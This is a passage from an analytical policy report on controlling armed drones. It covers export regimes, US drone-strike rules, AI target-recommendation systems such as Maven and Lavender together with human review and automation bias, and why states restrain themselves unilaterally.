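China is not a member, but it agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and it says its export models fall just below Category I. Turkey has been a member since 1997 and could sell the TB2 to dozens of countries without breaching the guidelines. Saudi Arabia and others have bought its larger Akinci, which carries well over 500 kg, and those sales are much harder to reconcile with a presumption of denial.

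### The United States changes its reading

American manufacturers complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors because of the regime. In 2018 the United States proposed moving slower drones into Category II, but the members, who decide by consensus, did not agree. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*, the Trump administration announced in July 2020 that it would unilaterally treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 km/h, including the Predator, the Reaper and the unarmed Global Hawk, as Category II. Cruise missiles stayed in Category I. The Biden administration kept the change.

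The second change, in September 2025, went further. The State Department began reviewing drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter jets, case by case under its general arms-sales policy. An official told Reuters (2025) that the United States would become "the premier drone provider instead of ceding that space to Turkey and China". The change immediately opened the way for the sale of more than 100 MQ-9s that Saudi Arabia had requested. The United States still would not sell large drones to Ukraine because it feared that the technology would fall into enemy hands (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*).

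The case for the change is good when judged on the aircraft alone. An F-16 carries more than a Reaper and flies faster, but the MTCR never restricted its sale, because it has a pilot. In *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, Ford (2020), then the responsible assistant secretary of state, presented the first change as a way to implement the presumption of denial responsibly. RAND, a research institute, has also played down the danger that buyers will turn such drones into cruise missiles.

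The damage is more likely to appear in other parts of the regime. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that relaxing the controls on drones could legitimise relaxing them on conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Russia is also a member, and it now has an American precedent for reinterpreting an inconvenient guideline without consulting the other members. The Washington Institute (2025) welcomed the new policy but noted that it lacked clear principles on which drones Washington would sell to whom.

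### Rules for conventional arms

The 1996 Wassenaar Arrangement does for conventional weapons and dual-use goods roughly what the MTCR does for missiles. Its 42 members agree on lists of items and exchange information about sales, but each decides for itself whether to grant a licence. Civilian drones are listed by how long they can fly, starting at 30 minutes.

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is the only one of these instruments that is legally binding. It covers armed drones as combat aircraft. Article 6 forbids a party to approve an export if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Article 7 requires it to assess other exports and refuse them if there is an overriding risk that the arms would contribute to serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law. The exporting state makes this assessment itself, and no outside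 body can overrule it. China joined in 2020. The United States, Turkey and Israel signed without ratifying, Russia never signed, and Iran voted against the text.

In October 2016 the Obama administration put forward a political declaration specific to armed drones, whose text appears in CNAS's *Joint Declaration for the Export and Subsequent Use* (2016). It also covers "strike-enabled" drones, which carry equipment for delivering weapons. Its five principles affirm that international law applies to the use of these drones, support existing arms-control norms and export regimes, encourage voluntary openness about sales, and promise further talks. The 2015 US export policy had gone further by requiring buyers to agree not to use the drones for unlawful surveillance or unlawful force against their own populations.

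Forty-eight states had endorsed the declaration within a month. *U.S. Seeks Rules for Armed Drones Trade* (Jensen, 2016) reported that China, Israel, France and the United Arab Emirates had not. Russia had not endorsed it either. Lawfare predicted at the time that the declaration would do little to slow the spread of armed drones and might mainly hamper American exporters. By September 2017, 53 states had endorsed it, and a small group led by the United States was drafting more detailed, politically binding standards. Campaign groups objected that the principles were vague, according to *Joint civil society statement on US-led drone export initiative* (Minor, 2017). The US-led group does not appear to have published any standards since. The administration that took over the project wanted to sell more drones, and the sellers whose conduct the standards might have changed had never endorsed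 the declaration.

### Does one seller's restraint slow the spread?

Until 2011, only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones. Eighteen more countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019, and 11 of those bought from China, according to the essay by Horowitz and colleagues reprinted in Majalla. In the same years, the United States exported armed drones only to France.

*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) tracks which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019 and tests which traits went with each. A desire for status mattered, as did security threats such as terrorism. A country's form of government made no significant difference up to 2010. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely to pursue and obtain armed drones, and the paper puts the gap in acquisition at more than eight to one. Horowitz and colleagues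 attribute the change to China's entry as a seller, which gave more options to buyers that the United States would have refused.

The timing fits, but wars and uprisings also spread across the Arab world in 2011, giving several non-democracies a new reason to want armed drones. Individual cases help separate supply from demand. Horowitz and Schwartz, writing for the political-science site Good Authority, report that the Obama administration refused armed or advanced unarmed drones to Jordan, the United Arab Emirates and Iraq, and that all three then bought armed ones from China, so in these cases demand clearly existed before the Chinese sales. But these refusals became known because the buyers went elsewhere. The US government publishes no list of refused requests, so nobody can say what share of refused buyers gave up.

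The Chinese drones that countries bought in place of American ones were not always as good. Jordan put its Chinese drones up for sale within a few years, and in 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that only one of Iraq's more than ten was fully fit to fly. American restraint probably delayed the spread of armed drones somewhat and left some buyers with worse ones, effects that do not show up in a count of the countries that own them.

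Whether a refusal reduces harm depends on how many buyers switch and on what the first seller would have demanded of them. Let a be the harm that a typical buyer does with an American drone under American conditions, b the harm it does with a drone sold without conditions, and s the share of refused buyers who find another seller. Refusing ten buyers reduces harm only if 10·s·b is less than 10·a, or

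s < a / b.

If American conditions cut the harm from 10 units to 6, refusing to sell reduces harm as long as fewer than 60 per cent of buyers buy elsewhere. If the conditions change nothing, refusing reduces harm whenever even one buyer cannot buy elsewhere. The argument for selling therefore depends on Washington enforcing its conditions. It can do so by cutting off spare parts and ammunition, and France at one point needed American permission to deploy armed Reapers. But Saudi Arabia killed many civilians in Yemen with American bombs sold under similar conditions, and Washington seldom stopped the supply.

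The spread of armed drones matters less if they do little damage, but studies of their effects have reached different conclusions. Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz, in *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?*, found significantly less terrorism in the 18 countries that had armed drone programmes. Schwartz, Chin and Bartos (2025), in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse*, argue that drones have made civil wars longer, deadlier and harder to end. Both could be true, because a government may suppress attacks when only it has drones, while two sides with foreign suppliers, as in Sudan, can keep hitting each other indefinitely.

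### Turkey, Iran and the civilian workshop

In 2021 Horowitz called the spread of armed drones "inevitable because of Chinese exports". Yet China had delivered only 220 drones to 16 countries in a decade, according to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count cited in the University of Pennsylvania's *Combat Drones Made in China Are Coming to a Conflict Near You*. Turkey then took business from China, as China had from the United States. According to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), Chinese exports of larger drones tailed off once Turkey had seized the market, and War on the Rocks puts the Turkish share of the military drone market at 65 per cent. Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025) still regards China as the dominant exporter of combat drones. The sources probably disagree because some count all the drones sold so far and others count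 only recent sales.

If China stopped selling armed drones now, the result would be much the same as when the United States did. Iran would not fill the gap in every market, but Drone Wars UK has tracked larger Iranian drones to Ethiopia, Sudan and, through Russia, Ukraine. Altmann put the number of owners at about 40 in 2024, nearly twice what Horowitz and colleagues counted five years earlier.

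Even this count now seems dated because of small drones. Soldiers can arm a hobby drone with a grenade and a release mechanism, and workshops in Ukraine assemble attack drones from racing motors, cameras and radios. The Chinese company DJI has 76 per cent of the world market for small commercial drones, according to the Hoover Institution. DJI opposes military use of its products, but Ukraine adapts them for combat. An analysis reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025) mentions plans to buy millions of small attack drones and interceptors by 2026, with flight controllers, motors and sensors that often come from China. Armed groups buy drones and parts from the same commercial suppliers.

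### Which controls can still bite?

An export control on a part works if few firms make the part, if an inferior version would ruin the weapon, and if a customs officer can recognise it. Small electric motors and plastic frames meet none of these conditions. The American government has largely accepted this. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026) removed the licence requirement for exporting civilian drones that fly for less than an hour to most Wassenaar countries, on the ground that buyers could get them almost anywhere. The bureau expected to receive 30 fewer applications a year, which suggests that the old rule had covered little trade.

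In August the bureau raised the limit to three hours and extended the exemption to most destinations, provided the drone's range is under 300 km. The law firm Steptoe explains that the bureau kept strict controls on drones that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers and precise navigation sensors. Otherwise a buyer could order a cheap drone and remove these expensive parts. Sales of even ordinary drones to military users in certain countries also still need a licence.

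China drew a similar line two months later. Under rules in force since 18 November 2026, exporters need a licence for drones that fly for three hours or more (Chen, 2026, *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*). For drones that last between 30 minutes and three hours and can take off in a 25-knot wind, they need only a certificate, which they get by filing information before each shipment. The 30-minute and 25-knot thresholds match the Wassenaar list, although China has never joined Wassenaar. Governments can therefore use the same technical standard without a formal agreement, at least where each wants to protect its civilian exports.

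The more useful Chinese rules concern parts. Autopilots designed for drones need a licence, as do aircraft engines with more than 16 kilowatts of continuous power and radios that let one ground station fly more than ten aircraft. The engine of a Shahed-type drone produces about 37 kilowatts, so the engine rule covers a weapon that the MTCR's payload threshold excludes. A small attack drone has no such engine and usually flies for less than half an hour, so the rules control it mainly through its autopilot.

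Enforcement is the main weakness of sanctions on drone parts. Investigators who took apart Iranian drones in Ukraine found that most of the electronics carried American brands. Despite years of sanctions, Iran had obtained them through traders in third countries who bought and resold them. Such controls can raise a manufacturer's costs and delay its deliveries for months, but a determined state will usually get the chips.

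China's controls also serve purposes other than restraint. In August 2026 it began to review every export of listed drone parts to the United States case by case, with no simplified licences, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). The ministry cited non-proliferation, though the United States already had plenty of armed drones. Because China makes most of the world's drone motors and magnets, it can restrict a rival's production more effectively than any export regime has. It can also favour its friends, and manufacturers elsewhere respond by building supply chains outside the reach of Chinese licensing.

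### American rules for strikes outside war zones

The United States has used armed drones outside its declared wars for longer than any other country, and presidents have issued or restored rules for doing so four times since 2013. The rules apply outside "areas of active hostilities", and the White House decides which countries count as such areas. The ACLU's *Trump's Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents' Unchecked License to Kill* points out that the term has no basis in domestic or international law. Some of the rules are stricter than the law of war.

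| Rules | Who approves | Who may be a target | Protection of civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2013 | Senior officials of several agencies, and the president if they disagree | A person who poses a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans, if capture is not feasible | "Near certainty" of no civilian deaths or injuries |
| Trump, 2017 | Commanders, within a plan for each country | Members of a listed group, without proof of an imminent threat from the individual | "Near certainty" as a rule, but plans could set a lower standard for adult men |
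| Biden, 2022 | The president, for each name on the target list | Broadly as in 2013 | "Near certainty" again |
| Trump, 2025 | Commanders, without case-by-case approval from Washington | Broadly as in 2017 | As in 2017 |

The Biden rules covered every country except Iraq and Syria, according to Lawfare. The ACLU objected that their protection of civilians did not apply when American forces struck in "collective self-defense" of a partner's troops. President Trump rescinded the Biden rules on 30 January 2025 and restored those of his first term, as the White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) confirms. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then signed a directive that let commanders target a wider range of people, according to CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes*.

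Official figures allow only a rough comparison of civilian deaths before and after the 2013 rules. In 2016 the Director of National Intelligence reported 473 strikes outside active war zones from 2009 to 2015, with between 64 and 116 civilian deaths, or one death for every four to seven strikes. Outside groups had counted between 200 and 900 deaths. For 2016, the government reported 53 strikes and one civilian death. An improvement would be expected from the 2013 rules, but the campaign in Pakistan had also shrunk for other reasons, and the 2009–2015 total includes strikes from before and after the rules took effect. In 2019 President Trump ended the annual report that included the CIA's strikes, so nobody can extend the comparison to the later rules.

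The number of strikes is easier to track, and Somalia is the clearest example. By the US military's count, strikes there rose from 35 in 2017 to 63 in 2019. Part of the rise came before the 2017 rules, because in March of that year President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which suspended the Obama rules there. When President Biden took office in January 2021, he required White House approval for strikes while his staff reviewed the policy, and the United States carried out none in Somalia for six months. After the Biden rules ended in 2025, it carried out more than a hundred in a year. The rules probably explain a good part of these changes, since the pause began the same week as the approval requirement. They do not explain all of them, because most American troops had left Somalia just before the pause and the Somali government was on the offensive in 2025.

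The military used the gap in July 2021 for the strike that ended the pause. It justified the strike as the defence of Somali partner forces, so it did not need the White House's permission.

Reclassifying an enemy has a similar effect to changing the rules. The White House's report lists strikes in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific since September 2025 against alleged drug-trafficking organisations that the administration had designated as terrorist. It describes the strikes as self-defence and cites the president's own constitutional authority as their legal basis.

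### Did American practice set a precedent?

Critics of American drone strikes have long argued that other governments would copy them. CNAS (2017) urged Washington to act in ways that reinforced the norms it wanted others to follow. *Long Time Coming*, a University of Copenhagen study, dates the practice to 2002, when a Predator drone in Yemen killed a suspect in the USS Cole bombing. Many governments have carried out drone strikes since. Nigeria has attacked Boko Haram, Turkey has attacked Kurdish militants, and Saudi Arabia and the Emirates have attacked their opponents in Yemen and Libya.

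The fact that these governments began drone strikes after the United States did is weak evidence that they copied it, because all of them had enemies and most had only just acquired armed drones. Better evidence would be a government citing American practice to justify its own, internal papers in which officials weigh that practice, or a government that had armed drones earlier but didn't use them until the United States had. Several of the usual examples also differ from American practice. Nigeria's strikes on its own territory, in a war it was already fighting, resemble ordinary air attacks more than the killing of a suspect in a country at peace.

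The closest thing to a citation of American precedent is a legal argument Turkey made about Syria. In 2014 the United States told the UN Security Council that it could attack Islamic State in Syria because the Syrian government was unwilling or unable to deal with the threat. Ten months later, Turkey used nearly the same words in a letter to the Council. This is good evidence that Turkey borrowed the justification but poor evidence that it copied the conduct, because it was sending crewed jets after Kurdish fighters in Iraq long before it had armed drones.

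The United States may itself have followed Israel's example. Israel was openly killing Palestinian militants from helicopters in 2000 and 2001. The American ambassador publicly condemned the practice in July 2001, sixteen months before the United States carried out the strike in Yemen.

No study appears to have tested the precedent claim directly, but changes in American rules allow a rough test. If other governments took their standards from Washington, some should have tightened their rules after 2013 or 2022, but none is known to have adopted a "near certainty" standard because the Americans had one. Governments may be more likely to follow a precedent that permits an action than one that forbids it, because a government looking for an excuse needs only one example. If so, Washington has reason to avoid new justifications for force, such as the one for the boat strikes, but little reason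 to expect that others will copy its restraint.

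## Who controls AI that proposes targets for people to approve?

American rules for drone strikes outside war zones specify who must approve a target. Targeting software leaves that person in place but changes how many targets arrive for approval, how fast, and with what information. Such software mostly falls outside the Geneva talks. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, notes that the UN expert group there deals only with lethal autonomous weapons. If software proposes 500 targets in a morning and an officer accepts each one with a click, the army has not used an autonomous weapon. Some equipment can operate either autonomously or under an operator's control. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) gives the example of the Patriot missile battery, which can wait for its operator to fire or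 engage by itself in "auto-fire" mode.

At the talks in August 2024, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2024) expressed horror at reports that Israel was using target-proposing software in Gaza. The expert group's drafts later covered the subject briefly, and a May 2025 version asked states to counter automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice.

### From sensor data to a strike

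Suppose again that an army has taken over a civilian truck, and its enemy uses a platform like the American Maven Smart System. The targeting process runs roughly as follows.

1. Drones, satellites, radars and intercepted messages feed the platform. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the US command for the Middle East drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. An image-recognition model finds the truck in a video and draws a yellow box around it.
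3. The platform links the truck to other records, such as a radio signal from the same spot or an earlier sighting at an ammunition depot.
4. Software scores the truck on how likely it is to be military and how much it matters, then ranks it against other candidates.
5. Staff check the nomination against intelligence files and a "no-strike list" of places such as schools. A specialist matches it with a weapon, and a lawyer advises the commander.
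6. The commander approves or rejects the strike. If it goes ahead, sensors record the damage.

Much of this saves analysts tedious work. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

Scoring is riskier when the targets are people, because fighters without uniforms look like everyone else. Software can compare a person's movements and contacts with those of known suspects, but someone has to set the threshold for a match. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 adults in an area are fighters. At a loose threshold, the software flags 80 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of everyone else. That is 1,600 fighters and 980 civilians, so 38 per cent of the people flagged are civilians. At a strict threshold, it flags half the fighters and 0.1 per cent of everyone else, and 9 per cent of the people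 flagged are civilians. Whoever sets the threshold therefore has more influence over civilian deaths than an officer who approves a single name.

### Israel's systems in Gaza

The Israeli military has used a program called the Gospel, which recommends buildings to attack, and another called Lavender, which deals with people. Some of this is on the record. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that an AI system had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war, while analysts had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

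The most serious claims come from six unnamed intelligence officers quoted by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 in April 2024. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that a sample check had found about 10 per cent of its identifications to be wrong, and that reviewers sometimes spent 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that it belonged to a man. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly used phone locations to alert operators when a marked person reached a given place, which the officers said was often the family home.

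The military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also think the reports of approval within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. That would shift responsibility to commanders, but it would not make the strikes any more accurate. Records of how long reviewers looked at each name could settle the dispute over the 20 seconds, but Israel has not published any.

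### Maven and the war with Iran

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, dates the software's first uses in Iraq, Syria and Somalia to December of that year. During the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Barisha, Syria, the software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Shabibi takes the account of the software's role from a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

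Google left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. This comparison measures efficiency, and CSIS gives no error rate for either group.

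The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in about a month. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an official statement confirming the use of AI tools, which turn work of "hours and sometimes even days into seconds". The White House said that all the targets were legitimate, while news media showed damage to civilian buildings, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

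The contribution of a commercial language model is much less clear. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the *Washington Post* reported that Maven, with Anthropic's model Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. George Washington University's *Anthropic’s Claude AI is Central to U.S. Military* (2026) says that two unnamed sources confirmed Claude was in use, and that the Pentagon had not explained how it used the model. By September, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), the *Post* was writing that a chatbot had identified nearly 1,000 targets.

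Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) disputes this picture. It describes Claude as an add-on that helps people work with Maven's other models and does not recommend targets, since the parts that combine data and assess damage are older than any language model. This account is more plausible as a description of how the software finds objects. But CSIS reports that language models can also look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest courses of action, and a summary or ranking affects which targets an officer looks at first.

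### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156, including 120 children, while other reports put it at 175 or more. Pete Hegseth said the United States was investigating and never targets civilians. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

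Reports so far point to outdated data. The building once belonged to a neighbouring military base, which fenced it off some time between 2013 and 2016, but the Defense Intelligence Agency's records were apparently never updated. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unread because the relevant computer systems were not connected. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, which relies on anonymous sources, adds that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old satellite images with new ones.

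Defense One concludes that Maven let planners move faster than they could validate targets. That may be right, but slow planning can also fail to validate a target. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners chose the wrong building and checked it against databases that still had the embassy's old address. Speed makes such mistakes more dangerous because planners rely on many more old database entries in a day, without time to recheck them.

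### What a human approval rule secures

Suppose software proposes N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the errors. The number of wrong targets that pass is

N × e × (1 − c).

If 10 per cent of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong and reviewers catch half of the errors, the reviewers approve 50 wrong targets. The army has still complied with a rule that requires only human approval.

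The table shows the effect of longer review, assuming that every ten minutes finds half of the remaining errors. The last column also assumes that 30 per cent of the errors are of a kind the reviewer's data cannot reveal, as seems to have been the case at Minab. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Review time per target | Reviewer-hours for 1,000 targets | Wrong targets that pass if 5% are wrong | If 10% are wrong | If 10% are wrong and the data hide 30% of the errors |
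|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6 | 49 | 98 | 98 |
| 10 minutes | 167 | 25 | 50 | 65 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 6 | 13 | 39 |
| 60 minutes | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 31 |

Reviewing each target for 20 seconds achieves almost nothing, and halving the software's error rate helps far more. Half an hour per target is enough to remove most of the visible errors, but reviewing 1,000 targets a day at that pace would take 42 people working 12-hour shifts. A cell of 20 people would have about 14 minutes per target if they did nothing else. More time hardly helps with errors that don't show in the data. Reviewers can catch those only with new information, such as a recent satellite image or a phone call to someone who knows the town.

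The number of targets matters as much as accuracy. Suppose an army reviews a list of 100 proposed targets, of which 10 per cent are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors. They approve five wrong targets. If software cuts the error rate to 5 per cent but lengthens the list to 1,000, reviewers who still catch half of the errors approve 25 wrong targets, five times as many as before.

Pressure to lengthen the target list can also make it less accurate. In July the American commander in the region reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted their target list in Iran. An army in that position can slow down or accept proposed targets backed by weaker evidence.

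### How readily people defer to a machine

The share of errors that reviewers catch depends partly on how much they trust the software. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested this in 2022 with 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the wings and tail, then had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft in each of ten rounds. In most rounds, they then saw advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

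People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge trusted it too much, but this tendency levelled off among the best informed. A little knowledge of AI may therefore be worse than none, which matters for armies that give thousands of staff a short course on a new tool.

Kahn and Horowitz, with Resnick Samotin, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across the easier rounds with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the predicted rates of following it were about 8 per cent for the cadets and 18 per cent for the comparison group.

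Both groups also seemed to reject correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds, which Kahn and colleagues treat as a sign that distrust is more common than over-reliance. But the analysis seems to include rounds in which a cadet already had the right answer and kept it, which is not distrust. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in 44 per cent of them, there would be about 519 rounds in total, close to the 516 in the analysis.

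Officers at war would probably follow wrong advice more often than the 8 per cent found in the experiment, which would make human approval a weaker safeguard than that figure implies. The cadets gave an answer before they saw the advice, whereas targeting software shows its answer first. In the easier rounds, the picture also contained all the information they needed to find the mistake. They judged ten aircraft in a survey that took about 12 minutes, not hundreds of nominations under fire. Kahn and colleagues describe their results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and they call for tests on experienced officers. Until someone runs such tests, nobody knows how many errors a working targeting cell catches.

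The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. This is sensible if the description is true, but a manufacturer's exaggerated claim could make reviewers less careful.

Reliable software can have a similar effect. Lyell and Coiera, whose 2016 review Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people missed more errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose better software cuts the error rate from 10 to 2 per cent, but reviewers relax and catch only a tenth of the errors instead of half. Of 1,000 proposed targets, reviewers would then wrongly approve 18 instead of 50. If the army used the better software to propose about 2,800 targets, they would wrongly approve about 50 again.

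Distrusting a machine can also cause deaths. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. A rule that only requires people to be sceptical of machines would not have saved those passengers.

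### Rules for the software and its users

The clause dropped from the UN text would have required human review of AI-identified targets, and a stronger version could set a minimum time for that review. Armed forces object that a missile launcher may drive away within minutes, and that recognising a tank in an open field does not take half an hour. These objections are sound, but they do not apply to a building that has been in a database for years. A workable rule could therefore require more for targets that armies plan in advance, including a check against a recent image that the software did not use. It could exempt urgent attacks on forces that are firing or about to fire.

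Records would make such a rule enforceable, at least within an army. The platform could store each target it proposed, the score it assigned, what the reviewer opened and for how long. This would take little extra work because the review already happens on a computer. Armies would resist showing these records to outsiders because they reveal sources and methods. The sealed records that Altmann proposes for remotely controlled weapons could help with this problem.

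Testing would have to cover the people as well as the software. An examiner could add known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers catch, much as airport security does with fake weapons. Testing only the software would measure e but not c. Lawyers disagree about whether the Article 36 duty to review new weapons covers software that only advises. Commanders may object that the software is updated too often for a full review each time, but testing reviewers with a sample of planted errors would not require a long pause in operations.

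Limits on target types would be the strongest control. A state could let software propose tanks, launchers and radars as targets but forbid it to propose people based on their behaviour, a task in which even a good model produces many false matches. The military objection is that armed groups hide among civilians and that analysts have long used the same patterns without AI. The objection has some force, because banning the software would not stop an army from using bad evidence. But a ban would remove the means of applying that evidence to tens of thousands of people at once.

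Supporters of targeting software reply that strict rules could lead to more civilian deaths by delaying tools that would protect civilians. Blanchard and Bruun mention proposals to use AI to map critical infrastructure and improve estimates of civilian harm. Software that compared satellite images over time could have flagged the new wall and entrance at the Minab school. But Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them. He thinks checking the results of strikes matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision.

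The evidence so far does not show that the tools reduce harm. Shabibi found no evidence that early military AI did so in Somalia, and reports that civilian harm rose after its introduction. Maven may not have caused the rise, because American strikes there also increased in those years and the White House had loosened the rules. CSIS states that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but offers no comparison of errors to support this.

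Blanchard and Bruun set out three routes for governments, all of which they consider defensible: add the software to the CCW talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process, or adopt no specific approach. Adding it to the CCW talks would use an existing forum, but it would also give Russia and the United States more to object to. A separate process could cover the whole cycle from database to damage assessment, though it would have to attract the states that use the software most. In any forum, other governments would struggle to verify a promise about review, because they cannot see how long an officer looked at a screen. An army can adopt longer reviews, logs and planted errors without waiting for its rivals, and this would cost it little speed against fixed targets that it plans days ahead.

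## Will a state restrain itself if its rivals do not?

An army loses so little by spending longer checking fixed targets that it has no reason to wait for its rivals to do the same. Unilateral restraint, a limit that a state puts on itself without a matching commitment from its rivals, is harder to explain when the weapon is useful. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who shows restraint always does worse than if they had defected. Yet states have renounced whole classes of weapons on their own, and at least one renunciation lasted for decades while the main rival did the opposite.

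### Three reasons to hold back

A government may give up a weapon because it has little use for it, because it objects to the weapon whatever others do, or because it hopes to draw others in. These reasons can add up. Let u be the military benefit that the state forgoes and o the weight it gives to its own objection. Let b be what it would gain if its rivals held back too, and p how much its example raises the chance that they will. Holding back is worthwhile if

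o + p·b ≥ u.

Suppose u is 2, o is 1, b is 5 and p is 0.3. The left side is 2.5, which is more than u, so the state holds back. If its main rival then openly builds the weapon and p drops to 0.1, the left side falls to 1.5, which is less than u, and the state should arm. A state that values the weapon at only 1 would hold back in both cases.

A rival's weapon may also change u, depending on whether the same kind of weapon is a good defense against it. Anthrax does not protect anyone against anthrax, but an autonomous interceptor may be the only thing fast enough to stop an autonomous swarm.

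| Main reason for restraint | What a rival's arming should do | What should end the restraint |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is of little use | Nothing, unless it makes the state's own weapon more useful | A new threat, or a better version of the weapon |
| The state objects whatever others do | Nothing, even if restraint becomes costly | A change of government or of values |
| The state hopes to draw others in | Weaken the restraint, perhaps after some years of persuasion | Clear signs that the rivals who matter will not follow |

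Official statements do not show which of the three reasons explains a state's restraint, because governments tend to cite humanitarian concerns whichever one applies. The most informative cases are those in which a state restrained itself even though the weapon would have been useful and its rival had it.

### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research. His officials thought the weapons too slow and unpredictable for the battlefield, and they already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, so a ban would help preserve the American lead.

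The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66. The United States never rebuilt its biological arsenal, although American officials suspected a violation within a year and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

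This is the clearest case of a state continuing to restrain itself when its rival did not, but it is poor evidence that principle alone can sustain restraint. American germs would not have made a Soviet attack any less deadly, so u stayed low whatever Moscow did. As an attempt to get other states to follow, the policy produced a treaty but failed with the Soviet Union, the state that mattered most. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who later moved to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon, although the Americans destroyed their stocks and dismissed researchers. Alibek had an interest in explaining his own work, so his memoir may overstate how sincerely they disbelieved him.

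### Submarines and gas in the Second World War

Armed forces sometimes misjudge a weapon's usefulness, and their judgement can outweigh both the rules and the enemy's conduct. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation Under Fire* (1995) compared how the main powers of the Second World War treated submarine attacks on merchant ships, the bombing of civilians and the use of gas. He concluded that each armed force's established idea of how to fight, which he calls its organisational culture, explained restraint better than the clarity of the rule did.

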